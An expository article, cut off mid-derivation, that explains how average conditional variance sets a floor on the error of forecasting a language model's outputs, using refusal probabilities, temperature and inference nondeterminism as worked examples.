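# The Conditional Variance as a Lower Limit on Error in Predicting a Model's Behaviour

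## The result and why it holds

In statistics, the conditional variance of a quantity Y given another quantity X is the variance of Y among cases with the same value of X. Its average over all cases, written E[Var(Y|X)], is a lower limit on the mean squared error of any method that predicts Y from X alone, whether that method is an expert's judgement or a neural network. This is a standard result in regression analysis, and textbooks prove it in a few lines.

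The result has a newer use in predicting the behaviour of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers and testers want to know in advance what a deployed model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, how well it will score on a task, or how long its answer will be. But the same model can respond differently to the same request on two occasions, and a forecast based only on the request cannot predict the difference. The average conditional variance measures the error from this source, which neither skill nor more data of the same kind can remove.

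The target, Y, is the numerical feature of the model's output being predicted. The observables, X, are everything the forecaster may see before predicting. A forecaster is any rule, program or person that turns observables into a prediction. A run is one execution of the model on one input, which yields one output.

### From one prompt to many outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far, which is called the context. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the context "So long and thanks for", after which "all" might have probability 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws a token that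 marks the end of the reply or reaches a length limit. Each draw changes the context for all later draws, so two runs of the same prompt that differ in one early word can produce quite different replies.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. A prompt therefore determines a distribution over outputs rather than a single output, and so also a distribution for any number computed from an output. For example, the probability that the model refuses a prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that count as refusals.

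Operators can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, which rescales the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the single most probable token. This should make the output fully repeatable, but often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. That order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which changes from moment to moment. The differences are tiny, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that those in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning.

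Refusals vary in this way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds at each (a seed is the number that starts the random number generator). Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once in the twenty runs for 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model. Some of this variation reflects the changes in temperature, but at temperature 1.0 the five seeds alone changed the label for roughly 13 to 24 percent of the prompts. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. These models are small, and larger ones may well vary less. The theorem does not depend on these figures, but they make it reasonable to work with refusal probabilities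 strictly between 0 and 1.

### The quantities in the theorem

Suppose a model receives flagrant and borderline requests in equal numbers. It refuses flagrant requests with probability 0.9 and borderline requests with probability 0.4. The target Y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The observable X is the prompt, and for simplicity we assume that anyone who reads a prompt can tell which kind it is.

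The expectation of Y, written E[Y], is its average over all cases, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, which is just the overall refusal rate. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

Var(Y) = E[(Y − E[Y])²]

A target that takes only the values 0 and 1, with mean p, has variance p(1 − p). The total variance in the example is therefore 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

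The squared error of a prediction is the square of its distance from the outcome. If refusal is coded as 1 and answering as 0, a prediction of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 when the model refuses and 0.49 when it answers. A loss is any rule that turns a prediction and an outcome into a penalty. Squared error is one of several losses, and the others have lower limits with different formulas.

The conditional mean, E[Y|X], is the average of the target among cases with the same observables: 0.9 for flagrant prompts, 0.4 for borderline ones. The conditional variance is the spread around that average among the same cases:

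Var(Y|X=x) = E[(Y − E[Y|X=x])² | X=x]

The conditional variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for flagrant prompts and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for borderline ones. *Conditional Expectation and Projection*, a chapter of Hansen's textbook *Econometrics*, stresses that the ordinary variance is a single number, whereas the conditional variance is a function of the observables and generally differs from one value of X to the next. The lower limit on error is the average of the conditional variance, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.165.

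### The theorem and its proof

Let g(X) be the prediction of any forecaster whatever. Then

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(E[Y|X] − g(X))²]

The left side is the forecaster's expected squared error. The floor, E[Var(Y|X)], does not depend on g, so the forecaster cannot change it. The remaining term, the excess error, is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the forecaster predicts the conditional mean (except perhaps on a set of values of X that has probability zero).

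For the proof, hold the observables at one value x. Write m for the conditional mean E[Y|X=x] and g for the prediction g(x). With x held still, both are plain numbers. Subtract m and add it back:

Y − g = (Y − m) + (m − g)

Square both sides:

(Y − g)² = (Y − m)² + 2(m − g)(Y − m) + (m − g)²

Now average over all the cases in which X equals x. The average of (Y − m)² is the conditional variance, by definition. The number (m − g)² is a constant and averages to itself. In the cross term the factor 2(m − g) is also a constant, so it moves outside the average and leaves

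2(m − g) × E[Y − m | X=x] = 2(m − g) × (m − m) = 0

because m is by definition the mean of Y among exactly these cases. Hence

E[(Y − g)² | X=x] = Var(Y|X=x) + (m − g)²

Averaging this line over the values of x, weighted by their probabilities, gives the theorem. Kempthorne (2016) uses the same argument in *Prediction*, a set of MIT lecture slides, first for a constant prediction and then at each value of the observables.

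The proof depends on the cross term being zero, which can also be shown more intuitively. The difference Y − E[Y|X] is what remains of the target after the best use of the observables, and it averages zero among cases with the same observables. Angrist and Pischke, in *Making Regression Make Sense*, prove from this that the remainder is uncorrelated with every function of X. If it were correlated with some function of X, a forecaster could use that function to improve the prediction, which would contradict the claim that E[Y|X] already makes the best use of the observables. The gap between the conditional mean and a rival prediction g(X) is itself a function of X, so it too is uncorrelated with the remainder, and the cross term is zero. Kempthorne adds a geometric reading for targets with finite variance, in which random quantities are vectors and the expected square is squared length. The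 functions of X then form a flat space, the conditional mean is the foot of the perpendicular from Y to that space, and the result is Pythagoras's theorem.

Nothing in the argument requires a straight-line relation between X and Y, a bell-shaped distribution, or an equal spread at every value of X.

A forecaster who knows both refusal probabilities exactly predicts 0.9 for every flagrant prompt and 0.4 for every borderline one. On flagrant prompts, the model refuses nine times in ten, with a squared error of 0.01, and answers one time in ten, with a squared error of 0.81, so the average is 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09. On borderline prompts, it refuses four times in ten, with a squared error of 0.36, and answers six times in ten, with a squared error of 0.16, so the average is 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.24. The expected error over both kinds together is 0.165, even though the forecaster has nothing left to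 learn about how the model responds to either kind of prompt.

Other forecasters do worse by exactly the amount of their excess error:

| Prediction for flagrant prompts | Prediction for borderline prompts | Expected squared error | Floor | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 0.010 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.165 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.085 |

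The forecaster who predicts 1 and 0 has rounded each probability to the likelier outcome. This gives a larger squared error on average than predicting 0.65 every time, because each miss adds a full point. Rounding is natural if the goal is to name what will happen, and it names the right outcome 75 percent of the time.

The best prediction need not be a possible outcome: it can be 0.9 even though each run is scored 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) applies the same decomposition to vector targets, where the problem is more troublesome. The task is to predict a numerical representation of a missing stretch of text. Under squared error, the best prediction is the probability-weighted average of the representations of all possible completions. When the plausible completions differ widely, that average may resemble none of them.

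For observables that take a limited number of values, the theorem becomes a weighted sum over groups, as in the refusal example. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, states it in that form. If a share pₖ of the cases belongs to group k, with mean μₖ and variance vₖ, the expected error of a forecaster f is

Σ pₖvₖ + Σ pₖ(μₖ − f(k))²

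Yang uses a language model to predict people's responses in experiments, the reverse of the situation here. The algebra is the same either way, and Yang also concludes that no predictor, human or machine, can have an expected error below Σ pₖvₖ.

### The law of total variance and the ceiling on R²

Take a forecaster who ignores the observables and always predicts the overall mean, E[Y]. The expected squared error of that forecaster is Var(Y), by the definition of variance. The excess error is the average squared distance between the conditional mean and the overall mean, which is the variance of the conditional mean. Put these into the theorem and it becomes

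Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

This is the law of total variance. In the refusal example, the conditional mean is 0.9 or 0.4, each 0.25 away from the overall mean of 0.65, so its variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. Adding the average conditional variance, 0.165, gives the total variance, 0.2275. When the prompt is the only observable and the settings are fixed, the floor of 0.165 is the average within-prompt variance, which is the variance over repeated runs of the same prompt. The remaining 0.0625 is the between-prompt variance, which is the variance across prompts of each prompt's average.

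A common score for forecasters is R², the share of the target's variance that a forecaster explains:

R² = 1 − E[(Y − g(X))²] / Var(Y)

It is 1 for a forecaster who never errs and 0 for one who always predicts the overall mean. Since the expected error cannot fall below the floor, R² cannot rise above

1 − E[Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

For the refusals this ceiling is 0.0625 / 0.2275, or about 0.27. Someone who saw an R² of 0.27 without the ceiling would probably think the forecaster was poor, even though no better forecast from the prompt exists. The forecaster who rounds to 1 and 0 has an R² of about −0.10, which is negative because the overall mean would have been a better prediction.

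The ceiling depends on the joint distribution of X and Y, not on any fitted model. *X explains Z% of the variance in Y*, a forum post, argues that most explanations of "variance explained" blur this by defining the phrase through a fitted regression. In the post's example, the side length of a cube of water determines its volume almost completely, up to measurement error. A straight line fitted to the data still leaves a good deal of variance unexplained, because the relationship is cubic. A fitted model's R² on the whole population is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling, but a low R² is no evidence that the ceiling is low.

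The ceiling also cannot be calculated from the overall refusal rate, because models with the same rate can have different ceilings. If the model refused every prompt with probability 0.65, the refusal rate and total variance would be the same as before, but the prompt would give no information about whether the model would refuse. The floor would then be the full 0.2275 and the ceiling 0. If the model instead always refused 65 percent of prompts and never refused the rest, the rate and total variance would again be unchanged, but the floor would be 0 and the ceiling 1.

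In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) applies the law of total variance to language models' test scores, calling the within-question part "prediction variance" and the between-question part "data variance". Wang describes the data variance as irreducible, whereas here the irreducible part is the within-question variance. Both usages are correct because the goals differ. Wang wants to estimate a model's average score over all the questions that a test might have contained. Running the model many times on each question averages out the within-question variation, but the variation due to which questions were included in the test remains. Someone forecasting a single run already has the prompt, so a good forecast can account for differences between prompts but not for the randomness of that run.

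### What the proof assumes

The conditional variance and its average must both be finite, or the floor is infinite and the theorem is of no use. Both are always finite for refusals, because the variance of a target that is either 0 or 1 never exceeds 0.25. Textbooks often assume more than this. Hansen's chapter, for example, requires E[Y²] to be finite, which is equivalent to a finite Var(Y). Kempthorne states the weaker condition that either every forecaster has an infinite expected squared error or the conditional mean is the best predictor. A finite Var(Y) is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Suppose X has a finite mean and an infinite variance, and Y is X plus or minus 1, decided by a fair coin toss. Then Var(Y) is infinite, but the conditional variance is 1 at every value of X, and a forecaster who predicts X has an expected squared error of exactly 1. The ceiling on R² does fail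 in this case, because its formula divides by Var(Y). Output lengths can have tails long enough for this to matter in practice.

All the cases must also come from one fixed joint distribution of X and Y, which means the same mix of prompts and the same probabilities of response throughout. If nine prompts in ten were flagrant, the floor in the example would be 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.105, even with the same model. If the developer retrains the model, the conditional means may change, and if they do, a forecaster who still predicts 0.9 and 0.4 will have excess error. The theorem holds within each population, but it does not justify applying a floor computed in one population to another.

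Finally, the forecaster must have no information about Y beyond X. It may toss coins, or be a language model with random outputs, as long as that randomness is independent of the run to be predicted. It may also have learned from past data. The University of Michigan's *Bias-variance decomposition derivation*, a note for a statistics course, points out that the decomposition remains valid for a fitted predictor because the test case is independent of the training data. Without that independence, the decomposition fails. If the training data included the run to be predicted, a forecaster that had memorised it could achieve an error of zero. A forecaster that had seen the first words of the reply could also get below the floor. Neither case refutes the theorem, because these forecasters had information that was not in the X used to compute the floor.

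### More observables never raise the floor

Let Z be a further observable. Anyone who can forecast from X can also forecast from X and Z together, by ignoring Z, so the best forecast from both is at least as good as the best forecast from X alone. The law of total variance, applied among cases with the same X, gives the size of the gain:

E[Var(Y|X)] − E[Var(Y|X,Z)] = E[Var(E[Y|X,Z] | X)]

The right-hand side is an average of variances, so it cannot be negative. It is zero if Z never changes the conditional mean, for example when Z is the day's weather in a distant city.

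In the refusal example, the floor falls as the forecaster observes more. With no observables, it equals the total variance, 0.2275. Reading the prompt lowers it to 0.165. Now suppose that the refusal probability of 0.4 for borderline prompts is an average over two equally common values of a setting the forecaster has not seen, and that the model refuses these prompts with probability 0.7 under one value and 0.1 under the other. The conditional variances are then 0.21 and 0.09, which average 0.15, down from 0.24 without the setting. For a forecaster who sees the setting as well as the prompt, the floor over all prompts is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.12.

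The lower limit can be zero. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that accepts a seed with each request and can then repeat its outputs exactly, even at temperatures above 0. If the observables include the seed, along with the prompt, the model and the settings, they determine the output, so the conditional variance is zero. This does not make the output easy to predict, since a forecaster would more or less have to run the model to find it. The theorem rules out errors below the limit but does not guarantee that any practicable forecaster can reach it.

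The guarantee also holds only on average, not in every case. In the example, the variance is 0.2275 before the forecaster reads the prompt. If the prompt is borderline, the variance rises to 0.24, so reading it leaves the forecaster slightly less certain. *JUCAL* (2026) gives an example from property sales. The recorded features of a home may put the chance of a sale near zero, and learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue moves the chance towards one half. Across all homes, the extra feature still reduces uncertainty on average.

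The machine-learning literature calls this floor "irreducible". Many authors divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from chance and which they call irreducible, and an epistemic part, which comes from ignorance and which more data can remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses these definitions but concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty are not absolute, because they depend on the setting. In its example, two classes of points overlap when plotted by a single feature, so some classification errors look unavoidable, but the classes separate completely when a second feature is added. The variation at temperature 0 fits this view. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the output is determined for the server, which has every user's request, but random for an individual user, who has only their own.

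*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, raises a different difficulty. Some authors count as irreducible all the error left by the best predictor in a chosen class of models, while others count only the error that no predictor could remove because X lacks the necessary features. The floor is irreducible in the second, narrower sense, since the theorem compares all functions of X and not just those that some class of models can represent. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that an uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to the kind of new data that one may collect. The floor is irreducible only given X, so collecting more cases with the same observables does not change it, but collecting more observables for each case may lower it.

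### The variance term of the bias-variance decomposition

Many readers will have met a similar formula in courses on machine learning, where the expected error of a fitted predictor splits into squared bias, variance and irreducible error. The variance in that formula is not the floor. Write ĝ(x) for the prediction at x of a forecaster who has learned from a random sample of training data. The Michigan note derives

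E[(Y − ĝ(x))² | X=x] = bias² + Var(ĝ(x)) + Var(Y|X=x)

where the bias is the gap between the conditional mean and the average prediction over all the training samples that the forecaster might have drawn. Var(ĝ(x)) is the spread of the predictions across those samples. Together, squared bias and Var(ĝ(x)) make up the excess error, and only Var(Y|X=x) contributes to the floor.

Suppose a forecaster has watched ten earlier runs on each kind of prompt and predicts the observed share of refusals. The prediction is right on average, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 0.09/10 = 0.009 for flagrant prompts and 0.24/10 = 0.024 for borderline ones. Adding the average of these, 0.0165, to the average conditional variance of 0.165 gives an expected error of 0.1815. With a thousand earlier runs on each kind, the expected error would be about 0.1652. The prediction's variance and the conditional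 variance here arise from the same randomness in the model, but the forecaster can reduce only the first by averaging over more runs, because the run to be predicted happens once.

More data may not remove the bias. Yang includes forecasters that cannot represent the true distribution however long they train, and finds that their expected error converges to the lower limit plus the average squared bias that remains.

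Research on AI safety now also uses "bias" and "variance" in another sense. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits the errors that AI models make into squared bias and variance, where bias means consistent pursuit of the wrong objective and variance means randomness in the model's behaviour. These are the model's own errors, and no outside forecaster is involved. Variance in this sense is much closer to the within-prompt variance than to the textbook term, since it too concerns how much a model's behaviour differs from run to run. Bias in this sense does not make a model harder to predict. If a model gives the same wrong answer on every run, its within-prompt variance is zero, and anyone who has seen the answer once can predict it perfectly.

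## Choosing what to predict and what the forecaster may see

The lower limit on error in predicting a language model's behaviour, E[Var(Y|X)], depends on the target Y, the observables X and the population of prompts. Changing any one of these can move the limit from zero to the full variance of the target. Calling a model "hard to predict" therefore means little unless we specify all three.

### Target and population

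*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent, a language model that can call software tools. A customer disputes a refund, and the model has four possible next steps. It looks up the order with probability 0.637, passes the case to a person with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. The conditional variance is 0.637 × 0.363 = 0.231 if the target is whether the agent looks up the order, and 0.019 × 0.981, or about 0.019, if the target is whether it denies the request. The first value is about twelve times the second, although the model and the input are the same.

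The exact wording of a model's reply usually varies far more between runs than the action it leads to. Two differently worded replies may lead to the same tool call, so a forecaster can sometimes predict the tool call even when it cannot predict the wording. Two scores computed from the same text can also differ in how much they vary between runs. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), differences between runs of the same model and prompt accounted for a share of the variance about three times as large for the number of ideas as for their originality.

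The population affects both the floor on error and the ceiling on R². If it consists of a single prompt that many people send, all of the target's variance is within-prompt variance, so the ceiling is 0 even if the model gives the same answer 99 times in 100.

### Forecasting from part of the input

A forecaster often sees only some features F of the full input X, such as its topic. Since F is a function of X, seeing X instead of F amounts to gaining further observables. The earlier formula for that gain, rearranged, becomes

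E[Var(Y|F)] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[Var(E[Y|X] | F)]

The first part is sampling randomness, which remains even for someone who sees the whole input. The second comes from inputs that look alike to the forecaster but have different average outcomes. It measures the information missing from F, which better features can recover.

Return to the model that refuses flagrant requests with probability 0.9 and borderline ones with probability 0.4. Suppose the forecaster sees only whether a prompt is about chemistry or history, two equally common topics. Of the chemistry prompts, 80 percent are flagrant; of the history prompts, 20 percent are. The refusal rates by topic are then

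- chemistry: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, with variance 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16
- history: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, with variance 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

The floor for this forecaster is the average, 0.205. This is the sum of 0.165, the floor for someone who reads the whole prompt, and 0.04, the second part of the formula. The 0.04 is the variance of the refusal probability within each topic, where it takes two values 0.5 apart in proportions of 0.8 and 0.2, so its variance is 0.5² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04. The highest possible R² is about 0.10 when predicting from the topic and 0.27 when predicting from the whole prompt.

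Features can also leave out information that looks trivial, such as the exact wording of a question. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered test questions with typos, extra spaces and paraphrases that left the right answer unchanged, and recorded whether each model still answered correctly. The variance across versions of one question is the floor for a forecaster who knows the question but not how the user will word it, and it made up roughly half of the total variance for most of the openly available models. They ran each version only once, so their figure combines both parts of the formula and is an upper limit on the effect of wording alone.

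### From the topic to the random seed

The table extends the same example to richer sets of observables. It assumes that the hidden setting from before, which lowered the floor to 0.12, is the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's text. It also assumes that in four cases out of five the first words of the reply settle whether the model is refusing, and that in the fifth they give no information about it.

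| Observables, each row adding to the last | Who usually has them | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone | 0.2275 |
| Topic of the prompt | Anyone with summary statistics of use | 0.205 |
| Full text of the prompt | The user, or an auditor with logs | 0.165 |
| System prompt and sampling settings | The developer, or an auditor by agreement | 0.12 |
| First words of the reply | Anyone with the above who watches the reply appear | 0.024 |
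| Internal activations | Whoever runs the model | 0.024 |
| Random seed and full state of the computation | The operator of the server, who may not record them | 0 |

A forecaster who sees the topic knows the broad kind of request, and one who sees the full text knows the exact request. Adding the system prompt and settings removes uncertainty about the conditions under which the model answers. The only uncertainty left is about which tokens will be drawn, and the first words of the reply reveal some of those draws.

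These observables become available at different times. A monitor that can halt a reply midway can use its first words, but a developer who must decide whether to release a model cannot. People also can't be strictly ranked by what they can see. In the example, a user who sees the prompt and the first words, but not the system prompt, has a floor of 0.2 × 0.165 = 0.033. This is lower than the floor of 0.12 for a developer who knows the system prompt but must forecast before the reply begins.

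Internal activations are the numbers that the network computes between reading the text and scoring the next token. Showing them to the forecaster does not lower the floor on its error because, apart from rounding differences, the text and the model's weights already determine them. The activations contain the probabilities of the next token, but not which token is drawn. They can still make forecasting much easier because the forecaster does not have to compute the same information from the text and weights.

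### Inputs that the user cannot see

A person who types the same words twice may not be sending the model the same input. Haase and colleagues point out that users deal with a service that bundles the model with default settings and a system prompt. Hydari and Iqbal add other sources of variation: stored memories of earlier conversations, retrieved documents, the list of available tools, live databases and changes of model version. To a forecaster who sees only the user's words, differences in any of these look like randomness, but they belong to the second part of the formula because someone with the logs could explain them.

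Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found such an input while comparing replies from different types of GPU, the processors that run most language models. Llama 3.2's standard template writes the current date into the system prompt, so when a set of tests ran past midnight, some runs received a different system prompt. As a result, up to 37.60 percent of prompts gave different replies across GPUs where the replies would otherwise have matched. The effect looked just like hardware noise, but it disappeared once they set the date to a constant.

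Even a setting that the user chooses may not take effect. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 from every model. The documentation for one model, kimi-k2.5, lists its temperature as fixed, and the service that relayed the requests did not report the value it applied. The applied temperature is then part of the full input X but not of the forecaster's F.

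### What temperature does to the floor

If the network gives token i a raw score of zᵢ, the probability of that token at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Hydari and Iqbal work this out for their support agent, whose four steps have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If we treat each step as a single token, the conditional variances follow from their probabilities:

| Temperature | Probability of looking up the order | Conditional variance | Probability of denying the request | Conditional variance |
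|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.114 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.231 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.248 | 0.079 | 0.073 |

Raising the temperature can lower the floor. As T grows without limit, each step's probability approaches 0.25, and the conditional variance for looking up the order falls back towards 0.1875. Many services also apply cut-offs before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A forecaster who wants the exact distribution also needs these cut-off values.

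### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

At T = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token, so the floor given the full text should be zero for every target. On real servers it often isn't, because rounding makes the scores depend on the order in which numbers are added.

Floating-point arithmetic keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to the much larger number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The lab also repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, which counts against the common explanation that the order changes because the GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

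The order depends instead on the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request can share a batch with different requests each time it is sent, and that the resulting small differences pass from layer to layer until they change a token.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical.

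These counts also show that the lowest possible error depends on the target. Any feature of the first 102 tokens had zero variance. An indicator for whether the reply said "Queens" next had a variance of 0.992 × 0.008, or about 0.008. But a forecaster who had to name the complete reply could have been right at most 78 times in 1,000.

Rounding changes a token only when the two leading candidates are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 1,405 where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. Processing each text alone a second time changed nothing.

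A rate of 62 in 32,640 is only 0.19 percent, but a long reply has many steps at which a change can occur. If each step changed independently with that probability, about 61 percent of 500-token replies would contain at least one change. This estimate is rough because near-ties are more common in some texts than in others. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8 percent of replies to a set of mathematics problems differed between the two batch sizes. Training the model to separate its two top scores reduced this to 38.1 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

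Models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive to hardware and batch size. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (also published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*), Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. For a model of similar size that does not reason at length, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. With 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, all four figures fell to practically zero.

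Other measurements agree that outputs vary, though their numbers are hard to compare:

- Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperature 0. The number of distinct replies, divided by the number of runs, averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7 it was 0.99 for both. A model that never varied would score 0.03 to 0.05 on this measure rather than 0, so the second figure is close to the minimum.
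- *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) asked four models 13 times, at temperature 0, which lines of a program contained a bug. Depending on the model and the set of programs, between 42 and 87 percent of cases received at least two different sets of lines. Here the answers themselves varied, and not just their wording.

Batching may not explain everything. Nicholson ran llama3.1-8b locally, one request at a time and with fixed seeds, and still reports some variation.

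For a user who cannot see the batch or the hardware, almost all the variation at temperature 0 is in the second part of the formula. There is no sampling, so the first part is zero once X includes the full state of the server. This fits Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's description of the rounding differences as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than noise. In their tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests the software used the same order of addition for all three.

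Operators can remove most of this variation, but doing so usually slows the model down. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35 percent for its repeatable version of SGLang, compared with 61.5 percent for the original software from Thinking Machines Lab. Software that gives the same result for every batch size can still give different results on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues wrote replacements for the main matrix calculations that gave identical results on all three types of GPU they tested. Unless an operator states that it uses such methods, a user should assume that it doesn't.

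The problem persists at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the rounding differences shift the token probabilities, so they also affect which tokens the software draws. A seed alone therefore cannot guarantee a repeatable reply, and Hydari and Iqbal report that some commercial services that accept a seed promise only a best effort at repeatability.

### When the floor is zero and prediction is still hard

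The software draws tokens with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long stream of numbers that look random. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, takes the next number from the stream, and picks the token whose segment contains that number. If four tokens have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the number 0.45 selects the third, whose segment runs from 0.3 to 0.6. A forecaster who knows the seed and everything else that goes into the computation can therefore work out which tokens the software will pick, which brings the floor to zero.

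The theorem compares all functions of X, however long they take to compute, so the floor may be unreachable in practice. Suppose a generator has a 128-bit seed, and a forecaster who does not know the seed sees the first 1,000 bits of the stream and must predict the next one. There are far fewer possible seeds (2¹²⁸) than possible strings of that length (2¹⁰⁰⁰), so almost certainly only one seed fits. That seed determines the next bit, so the floor is practically zero. But to reach it, the forecaster would have to try an infeasible number of seeds. If the generator is cryptographically secure, no practical method does noticeably better than predicting 0.5 every time, which gives a squared error of 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who has seen none of the stream. A forecaster who knows the seed can compute the next bit by running the generator.

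Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove a general version of this. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a secure generator stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits, the entropy of the output is only k. But they show that the effective entropy is nearly n, as if every bit were random, for an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

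Running a language model with a known seed is often the only known way to get its exact text, as with a pseudorandom number generator whose seed is known. A table of answers is infeasible because, as Hydari and Iqbal calculate, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of just 20 tokens. Rerunning the model helps an auditor replay an incident, but it does not help someone who needs a forecast that takes less computation than the run itself. Nobody has shown that shortcuts are impossible, and for a coarse target such as refusal, a method that takes much less computation may be nearly as accurate.

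### Information that a limited forecaster can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to what a forecaster is able to compute. They start from a set V of permitted forecasters, each of which turns an observation x into a probability distribution for Y. The penalty is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The smallest expected penalty that any member of V can achieve is the V-entropy:

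H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in this penalty when the forecaster may see X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The symbol ∅ means that the forecaster sees nothing. Xu and colleagues require that members of V be able to ignore X, so usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative in a single case, when an observation misleads the forecaster.

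If V contains every possible forecaster, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information, which assumes unlimited computation. If each forecaster must instead predict a bell curve with variance ½, the log loss is the squared error (y − g(x))² plus a constant, where g(x) is the centre of the curve. Xu and colleagues show that when g must also be linear, the usable information equals Var(Y) times the R² of the best linear regression.

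The same idea extends the formula for coarser features. Let G be a set of permitted forecasters that see only F. The smallest expected squared error in the set is

E[Var(Y|X)] + E[Var(E[Y|X] | F)] + min over g in G of E[(E[Y|F] − g(F))²]

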